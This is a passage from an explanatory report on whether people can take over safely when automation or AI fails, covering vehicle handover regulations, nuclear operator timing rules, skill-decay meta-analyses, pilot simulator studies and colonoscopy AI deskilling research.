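UN Regulation 157 sets a legal procedure for handing control from the car to the driver. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control the car's speed and keep it in its lane without the driver's help. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h in January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2021).

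When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving while it waits. The version of the regulation on MarkLines, a car-industry information site, requires the car's displays to suspend anything unrelated to driving as soon as the demand begins. If the driver doesn't respond properly, the car must be able to stop by itself. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting that manoeuvre, but it may start at once if there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

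Ten seconds is well above the average time to a first response in experiments, but well below the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily. The two situations are not quite comparable, because a driver who gets a transition demand can look at the road while the car is still steering, whereas Merat's drivers had to catch up after the automation had switched off. The automatic stop protects a driver who never responds, but gives less protection to one who takes the wheel after three seconds without having seen a lorry in the next lane.

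The rules for ordinary driver assistance are different. Under UN Regulation 171, the system helps with driving but the driver remains responsible throughout. The driver therefore has to keep monitoring a system that usually works correctly, and be ready to deal with problems that trigger no warning.

Newer rules cover systems that do all of the driving, including in vehicles with no driver's seat controls. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved them in June 2026 and that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But one of them, UN Regulation 185, will not take effect before late January 2027, because a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

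According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the co-chair of the group that drafted Regulation 185 explained that it relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. This approach suits systems that vary widely, but it makes a driver's protection depend more on the quality of each manufacturer's evidence.

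The text does address whether the user is paying attention. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) concerns a provision on whether the user is looking at the area that matters for driving. But the details of the handover are still under discussion. On 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a further requirement, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the system cancel the handover and put the vehicle into a safe state if the user is not suitably engaged when the time for the transition runs out. They presented this as a clarification, which suggests they thought the approved text could allow a system to hand over to somebody who wasn't ready.

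### How nuclear plants prove that people are fast enough

A nuclear plant can test all of its operators, which a car manufacturer can't do with its customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore wants evidence that operators can complete a manual action in time if a plant's safety analysis relies on it, or "credits" it, in the NRC's term. These rules are about conventional plant equipment, but they set out the most complete version of the time test.

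NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) covers work outside the control room during a fire, such as reopening a valve that has closed by mistake. The time available runs from the cue for the action, such as an alarm, to when harm would occur if nobody acted. In the waterworks example, a six-minute delay in the alarm would cut this time from 20 minutes to 14. The time required includes diagnosing the problem, collecting tools, walking to the valve, turning it and checking that this worked.

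The NRC calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, when conditions vary. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

Reliability requires more time than a demonstration takes, because in a real fire the operator may find a locked door or a stiff handwheel, have to put on breathing apparatus, or be on the far side of the plant when the alarm sounds. The NRC also allows for differences between operators in strength, memory and reactions to pressure. When the time available is only tens of minutes and the work is complicated, the NRC expects a much more rigorous analysis and accepts that a simple yes-or-no judgement may be impossible.

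Some manual actions require little of the second step. Under the procedure, operators take these actions as soon as they know where the fire is, without waiting to see which equipment it damages. They may do some unnecessary work, but they don't use scarce time on diagnosis.

Chapter 18 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, last revised in 2016, gives a procedure for estimating how long manual actions in general take. The plant first breaks the action into small parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure and starting a pump, and estimates a time for each. It has to assume the minimum number of staff that its licence allows. If the action needs more people, the estimate must include the time to call them in. The plant may count only on alarms, displays and equipment that would still work during the event.

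Next, the plant has to justify its safety margin. The NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the NRC examines the case more closely and expects the plant to have people who did not make the estimates check them by at least two methods. The NRC also warns that the times in a 1994 industry standard came from tests with analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones. ANS has since issued a newer version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

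The crews then demonstrate the action in real time in a simulator of their own plant. At an operating plant, every crew takes part. Their average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available.

The second condition can change the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the crews have 30 minutes, the estimate is 15 minutes and the margin is 8. Three crews take 10, 11 and 23 minutes. Their average is just under 15 minutes, so they meet the first condition. But the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 31 minutes, so the plant fails the test. Using only the average, the plant would have approved a takeover that one of its three crews might not complete in time. A plant that fails has to change its design or its plan, and if no manual plan works, the NRC tells it to consider automating the action.

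A hospital or claims office could use much of this method. It knows who works each shift and could time all of them, not only the most experienced. Deciding when to start timing would be the hardest part, because the NRC starts at a cue and a silent AI failure may not provide one. The NRC partly deals with this for digital protection systems by asking plants to simulate a range of digital faults, including failures of the displays that operators rely on. An organisation that tested only a total outage of its AI system would miss the failures that take longest to notice.

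After passing the validation, a plant must keep monitoring whether operators can still do the work in time, and it must have controls that give reasonable confidence that they will keep the necessary skills. It doesn't have to repeat the full validation.

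## Which skills fade without practice, and how fast?

Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of use. A crew that completes a manual action in time this year could fail to do so in three years if it never practises in between. An operator whose skill has decayed may do the job badly even when they understand the situation, unlike one who is only out of the loop.

A takeover draws on several skills, which probably fade at different rates. In hand control, such as keeping an aircraft on its path, the operator continuously sees and corrects errors, and with enough practice this takes little thought. Recalling a procedure means remembering the right steps in order, often with nothing in view to show that one is missing. Diagnosis is hard to practise, because faults are rare and one fault may look nothing like the next. Keeping track of a situation is partly a habit of checking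 where things stand and what has to happen next, and operators no longer need that habit when a machine does the checking reliably.

### How much people lose

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies of disuse. In a typical study, people learned a skill, took a test at the end of training, and took it again after a period without practice. The size of the change is

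d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If trainees averaged 80 points at the end of training and 70 after the gap, with a standard deviation of 10, d would be −1.

People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making (d = −1.15), than on physical tasks, which need strength or coordination (d = −0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person's score fell below what about 87% of people had scored at the end of training on cognitive tasks, and about 77% on physical tasks. Part of this difference may arise because speed declined much less than accuracy (−0.32 against −1.00), and 28% of the results for physical tasks measured speed, compared with 13% for cognitive tasks.

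The effect of time is less clear than the paper's summary suggests.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and reported a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and d. (Their summary gives a d of −1.4 for gaps of more than a year, but their detailed results give −1.27.) But without the first row, which has only three results, the correlation drops nearly to zero. This doesn't mean skills stop fading after a week. The studies in each row involved different tasks and different people, and 88% of the results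 came from laboratories, so a row of easily forgotten laboratory tasks can show more loss than a row of memorable ones tested much later.

These data also do not settle whether people forget procedures faster than they lose hand control. Earlier reviewers had found that people retain continuous tasks better than fixed sequences such as preflight checks. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but they suspected the mix of tasks was responsible, since 85 of their 120 results for continuous tasks involved mental work such as problem solving.

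### How fast they lose it

A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), is better suited to estimating how fast skills fade. It covers 1,344 effects from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, and it treats time as a continuous quantity instead of sorting it into unequal categories. When the test measured accuracy, performance fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, or almost one standard deviation in a year. When it measured speed, or a mixture of speed and accuracy, performance fell by 0.06 standard deviations a month.

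The same analysis estimates how long it takes to lose half of what training added. For example, if training raised a score from 40 to 80, this is the time it takes for the score to fall back to 60. The estimates were about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

These estimates are averages over very different tasks, and they mostly describe people who had recently learned a skill, not experts with 20 years of practice. They also provide little evidence about work with no physical component, such as judging an insurance claim. The losses may be smaller in training that resembles real jobs. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects, found an average d of −0.38, less than half the overall figure in the 1998 analysis, and no clear linear relationship with the length of disuse. An organisation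 therefore can't look up a decay rate for its own work, but it would be unwise to assume that a skill is intact after a year without use. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

Relearning is usually much faster than learning. Tatel describes a 1906 experiment in which a psychologist taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for about two years and then retrained for 11 days. In early experiments of this kind, people needed less practice to regain their old level than to reach it the first time. Fast relearning helps a claims clerk, who can warm up on the first few cases after a failure if a colleague checks them, but not someone who has to get the first attempt right, as in resuscitation.

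Fast relearning also makes skills look more durable than they are. Many experimenters report one average for a series of attempts, so the score includes some relearning and hides how bad the first attempt was. Some people slow down to avoid mistakes. Tatel points out that a test of accuracy alone could then show no loss, while a test of speed alone could show a large one. A drill for an AI outage should therefore record the first attempt separately and measure both speed and errors.

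### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Studies of airline pilots are a better guide than studies of students to how professionals' skills change over a career, because pilots train thoroughly in flying by hand and then spend years with automation that does much of the flying. The automation in these studies did not involve AI.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had almost 18,000 flying hours on average. They built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and retested them. Those pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Casner's pilots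 had kept flying, so the researchers examined whether working alongside automation had preserved the skills that the earlier pilots had lost some of during their break.

To test hand control, the researchers removed the automation in stages. First the pilots flew with all the automation on. Then they switched off the autopilot but kept the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls. Finally they flew from the basic instruments alone, which pilots call flying on raw data. In all three conditions they followed a route programmed into the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point to the next.

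To test navigation, the researchers took away that computer. The pilots had to find their way using radio beacons and a paper chart, as they had all learned to do in their original training.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| *Hand control, on raw data* | |
| Off course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 |
| More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
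| Too far left or right on the approach | 1 of 16 |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed after abandoning the landing | 12 of 32 |
| *Navigation, without the computer* | |
| Failed to tune the beacon correctly | 1 of 16 |
| Set the wrong course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

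The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During arrival, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with all the automation on and 7 on raw data, which is not a large decline. They did much worse on raw data when they abandoned the landing and climbed away, a busy moment in which they missed 12 of 32 speeds, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The paper's text swaps these two conditions, but its table and its description of the difficulty both suggest that raw data was harder.) A skill that is good enough in calm conditions may therefore fail when the pilot has several things to do at once.

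Navigation was worse, and only one of the 16 pilots completed it without an error. Nearly all of them tuned the beacon and flew to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. They made errors when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

A sudden handover can't explain these errors, because the pilots were navigating for themselves throughout. They had a chance to understand the situation but did not keep track of it as it changed.

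### Noticing a fault but not diagnosing it

Casner and colleagues also staged three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally warns the crew of such faults.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
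| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But in the first two cases, around a third of the pilots did not look at a correct instrument elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude.

The third fault resembled the one on Air France flight 447. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, unlike the copilot flying that aircraft. But only five added thrust, and half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, including one who triggered it 13 times. The pilots would have scored very well if they had been tested only on diagnosing the fault.

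Pilots whose airlines had given them some practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, staff who rehearse the same AI outage every year may learn to handle that outage and little else.

### Why hand control lasted longer

One explanation is that the pilots had once practised hand control until it was automatic. Eleven of the 16 also still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp, although only two switched off the flight director as well. None ever practised navigating by beacon alone. The study therefore can't fully establish whether mental skills are more fragile or these pilots had neglected them more.

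The researchers had hoped that pilots could maintain their mental skills by following along while the automation worked, for example by checking each new course against the chart. To check whether they did, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With all the automation on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and triggered more stall warnings (r = .76).

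The correlation among these 16 pilots fits the idea that pilots who stop following the automation lose the ability to do the same work themselves. But it could also mean that some of them were more distractible, both while supervising and while navigating. The researchers also had no record of how well these pilots had navigated when they did it every week, so some of the errors may have been common even then.

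Most AI decision systems take over analysis and choice rather than manual control, so if mental skills fade fastest, skill loss may be a bigger problem in offices than in cockpits. Evidence from pilots alone can't establish this, however, and there is separate evidence on whether AI weakens the skills of clinicians and other users.

### Recent practice and fine control

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) gives a less reassuring picture of hand control. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand on raw data. The instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams, showed them how far they were from the ideal path. The pilots were grouped by rank (captain or first officer) and by fleet (short-haul or long-haul). Long-haul pilots make far fewer flights a month, so they get less practice at landing.

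The long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and a pilot's fleet predicted performance better than any other variable. Recent practice mattered significantly more than time since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the same type of aircraft.

An earlier study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400. But in the previous 30 days, the captains had averaged only 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6.

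Seven of the captains (26%) strayed further from the ideal path than their licensing standard allows, compared with two of the first officers (7%). The captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large, and they also varied more among themselves. Anyone using logbooks to choose the more reliable group would probably have chosen the captains.

The captains were also 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft, and had spent their latest simulator sessions mostly on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying. Any of these differences could have contributed. The later study addresses part of the problem by including long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, which separates rank from fleet.

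Ebbatson found a similar pattern in his 2009 thesis, before either study. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, he showed that manual flying in the few weeks before a test influenced performance more than a pilot's total career hours. He expected the effect to be stronger among long-haul pilots, which led Haslbeck and colleagues to test that group. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues published a paper on recent flying experience and manual handling in 2010. Casner and colleagues interpreted its results as showing a degree of "rustiness", with few errors that would have mattered in operation.

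### Can both results be right?

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured errors differently. Casner's team counted a pilot as off course on the approach only if the needle reached the end of its scale. The German researchers measured how far pilots strayed even when they stayed within limits, and the licensing limit was one dot, which is only partway along the scale. A pilot who drifted slightly past one dot would have failed by the German standard, but Casner's team would not have counted an error. Hand control could therefore become noticeably less precise and still be good enough to land the aircraft.

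The studies also made different comparisons. Casner's team compared the same pilots on different tasks, which can show that navigation went worse than hand control but reveals little about the effect of practice. They found no significant link between recent practice and hand control during arrival or approach, but with 16 pilots, of whom only two ever practised on raw data, they had little chance of finding one. Haslbeck and Hoermann had far more pilots and a large difference in practice between fleets, but they tested only one kind of task, so their results can't show whether navigation or diagnosis would have suffered more.

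How the pilots were recruited may also have affected the results. Casner's pilots were paid volunteers, while the airline scheduled nearly all of the 57 pilots in the earlier German study as part of their duties. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that pilots with good manual skills are more likely to volunteer. If they are right, Casner's Boeing 747 results somewhat overstate the manual skills of typical pilots.

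All of these airline studies are cross-sectional, meaning they compare pilots at a single time. They can show that pilots with less recent practice fly worse, but not that those pilots used to fly better. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do more of it, which would produce the same correlation without any decay in skill. The strongest evidence would come from testing the same pilots before and after they move from short-haul to long-haul flying, or from giving a randomly chosen half of them extra manual practice. The 1971 experiment tested the same people twice, but it studied a complete break of four months rather than years of partial disuse.

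Skill decay is the most likely explanation for much of the difference between fleets. Experiments show that skills fade when people stop using them, and pilots who seldom land by hand do it less precisely. How much skill pilots lose over a career is still unknown.

### What pilots and airlines report

Surveys are a poor substitute for such tests because people can misjudge their own skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence.

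Pilots are probably more reliable when they describe what their employers let them do. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. In the same survey, 92% wanted training to emphasise unexpected switches between automatic and manual flight more. These answers show that many pilots have limited opportunities to practise and feel underprepared, but they don't measure how well pilots fly.

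Managers may not know how well their pilots can fly manually, either. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Thirty per cent of them admitted that their knowledge of their own pilots' manual flying ability was limited. The survey did not test any pilots, so it is better evidence of a gap in managers' knowledge than of the skills crisis in the article's title.

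According to a working paper submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, the United States and Canada studied manual flying because early research had pointed to a loss of skill without regular practice. An ICAO working group later concluded that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that the group found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. That finding doesn't give a failure rate or show how quickly the deficiency develops.

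The allAfrica article *Air Traffic Control Is Becoming More Automated. Is Regulation Keeping Up?* describes doctoral research by a former air traffic services officer in South Africa, whose survey of controllers also pointed to declining manual skills and overreliance on automation. None of the participants knew how their operations already used AI, so they could not judge how much of the change was due to it.

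Records from real flights could provide better evidence. Halldale also describes an analysis of flights at one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This is measured behaviour. The analyst considered it poor technique, although it did not necessarily lead to bad landings. However, there are no earlier figures for the same pilots to compare it with.

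Airlines that keep such records could follow individual pilots for years and see whether their flying changes as they get less practice. But comments in the survey suggest that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the monitoring system will flag their mistakes. The records would then contain the least manual flying from the pilots who were least sure of their skills, and those pilots would also get less practice.

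## Does working with AI weaken people's ability to work without it?

The studies of airline pilots suggest that people lose skills when automation does the work, but nobody tested the same pilots before and after they came to rely on it. Some researchers have now made this before-and-after comparison with people who use AI, measuring their unaided performance, or how well they do a task without AI.

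People may perform poorly without AI because they have lost a skill, or because they still have it but make less effort after getting used to help. Newcomers may never have learned the skill. These problems can look the same when a system fails, but a refresher course does little for someone who has the skill but is making less effort, and isn't enough for someone who never learned it.

The best evidence about professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI tools analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

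### Two studies of colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, in which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those the same doctors did on AI-free days in the three months after it. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures under the new arrangement to give the doctors time to adjust.

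Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer / all colonoscopies

Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate to judge the quality of their work.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is easier to collect than a measure that needs a laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's own estimate of the polyp's size, and there is less evidence that it reflects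 good work.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| When they worked without AI | On AI-free days, while still using it on others | After losing it | After losing it |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 31.9% (216 of 678) |
| Detection without AI afterwards | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
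| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The odds are the number of colonoscopies with a find divided by the number without one. In Poland, the odds fell from 226/569, or 0.40, to 145/503, or 0.29. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.73, or 0.69 after adjusting for differences between the doctors and between their patients. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

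The Polish doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 145 of the 648 later patients. If they had kept up their old rate, they would have found one in about 184. In Norway, neither group changed significantly.

### What else changed in Poland

The Polish trial assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI by date, but only after the centres had introduced AI. The comparison between the periods before and after its introduction is therefore not randomised, and there were no centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

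Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have worked at a different pace, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers the lack of inspection times an important gap.

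Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which made almost no difference to the odds ratio. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because they did not know it for more than a third of the patients.

The results on days with AI also suggest that something other than lost skill lowered the detection rate. On those days, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were searching less carefully even with AI.

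The fall was also very uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did only about a quarter of the later procedures but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. The centres that started with the highest rates also lost the most. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why those centres fell furthest, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, since the rate went down at all four centres.

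Even if the AI caused the fall, doctors with 28 years of experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in so short a time, though they use the argument to rule out an unrelated drift in performance. A change in attention could still happen that quickly, and this is closer to what they propose: doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. That effect was recorded while the AI was on, so it does not show that doctors go on searching less when it is off.

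In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, which would fit this idea. But doctors found so few of them that a real change could easily have gone unseen. Reallocation would still be a problem for an organisation planning for an outage, because people would have to take over the part of the task they had practised less.

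Budzyń and Romańczyk became more cautious about their finding. They first told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". A few months later, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, they called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, classes the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, which seems right.

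### How large a loss the Norwegian results leave open

The Norwegian result is also easy to overstate. The study found no significant change, but it can't exclude a loss of about five percentage points in either group, which is not much smaller than the Polish loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower limit of the interval is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. For the inexperienced doctors, the lower limit is 0.79, which would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%.

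All three intervals include an odds ratio of 0.85, a loss of about three points. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams counted different things, but the studies' results conflict less clearly than their headlines do.

Other features of the Norwegian study could also have hidden a modest loss. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after losing the AI. All three had started with below-average detection rates, so doing so few procedures raised the group's average. This is why the group's raw rate rose by more than four points while the odds ratio, which adjusts for which doctor did each procedure, stayed close to 1. The odds ratio does not adjust for changes in the patients. After the AI was removed, the inexperienced doctors' patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Older patients have more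 polyps, and the doctors found fewer in patients with that disease, so polyps were probably more common in the last phase than in the first.

The Norwegian doctors may also have depended less on AI. With AI, the inexperienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, but the experienced group's did not improve (28.3% without AI and 26.7% with it). Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use the tool effectively, which would have made them less likely to become dependent on it.

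The two studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and their results are averages over all their work in the following months. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may be temporary and disappear once people stop using the AI. If so, both results could be right, and the harm would be worst in the first days without AI, which are the days that matter in an outage. Neither study reports results for those days separately, and the Polish doctors' AI-free days were part of a routine, so nobody has measured what happens when the AI fails unexpectedly partway through a morning's procedures.

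### Three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked each doctor's results with a running total that rises or falls as detection gets better or worse.

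Doctors' adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years. It improved among those who started with detection rates of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the others. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal.

The result offers some reassurance that AI did not cause a large, lasting loss of skill. But doctors also improve with practice over three years, and as Pedersen and colleagues point out, this improvement could have hidden some harm from the AI. Only a comparison with doctors who never used AI would show how much more the others might have improved without it.

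The adenoma detection rate also gives a doctor the same credit for finding one tiny adenoma in a patient as for finding a large one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the patients examined without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the group examined without AI may have included more patients with serious disease. Either way, a hospital that checks its doctors' unaided work should count serious findings separately.

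### Losing help partway through a task

Randomised experiments avoid many of these difficulties. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments, in which 1,222 people recruited online in the United States did short tasks. Some participants worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar that gave full answers on request. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and they had three more problems to do alone. The control group did all the same problems without AI.

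| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first version of the experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach 3 by asking the AI. The control group therefore lost more of its weakest members. In the second version, everybody took a short test without help before the experiment began, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is probably the better estimate for fractions.

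Each session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for adults to lose the ability to read. Participants received a flat fee and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so they had no particular reason to persist, and someone who skipped a problem had decided it wasn't worth trying.

The reading results give a rough idea of how much this matters:

share solved = share attempted × success rate on attempted problems

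The AI group attempted 92% of the final problems and solved about 83% of those. The control group attempted 99% and solved about 90% of those. If the AI group had attempted 99% with the same success rate, it would have solved 82% of all the problems instead of 76%, closing about half of the gap between the groups. This assumes that people would have done as well on the problems they skipped, which is probably generous. The other half of the gap could reflect less care by the AI group on the problems it did attempt, or the practice the control group got from having just solved five similar problems without AI.

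Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing answers arrive in seconds, they may feel that ordinary work takes unreasonably long. They also miss the experience of struggling with a problem and solving it, so they don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them directly.

How people used the AI was related to how well they did without it. In the second fractions experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. People who had the AI but said they did not use it solved 89%, far more than the control group, although the two groups had done almost exactly the same thing. They must have been more able or more determined to begin with, in ways that the easy first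 test did not pick up. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their result does not show that hints are harmless.

These experiments resemble an outage more closely than the colonoscopy studies do, because participants lost the help suddenly and were tested immediately. It is not known whether the effect lasts for an hour or a month. The loss of persistence may matter little for a pilot or a surgeon, who has strong reasons to keep trying when a system fails. It may matter more for a clerk who has to spend an afternoon on claims that the software used to settle in seconds.

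### Skills that people never acquire

Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may have no manual skill to lose. Liu and colleagues cite a paper on medical education that calls this never-skilling. It needs a different measurement from lost skill:

lost skill = unaided score before using AI − unaided score afterwards

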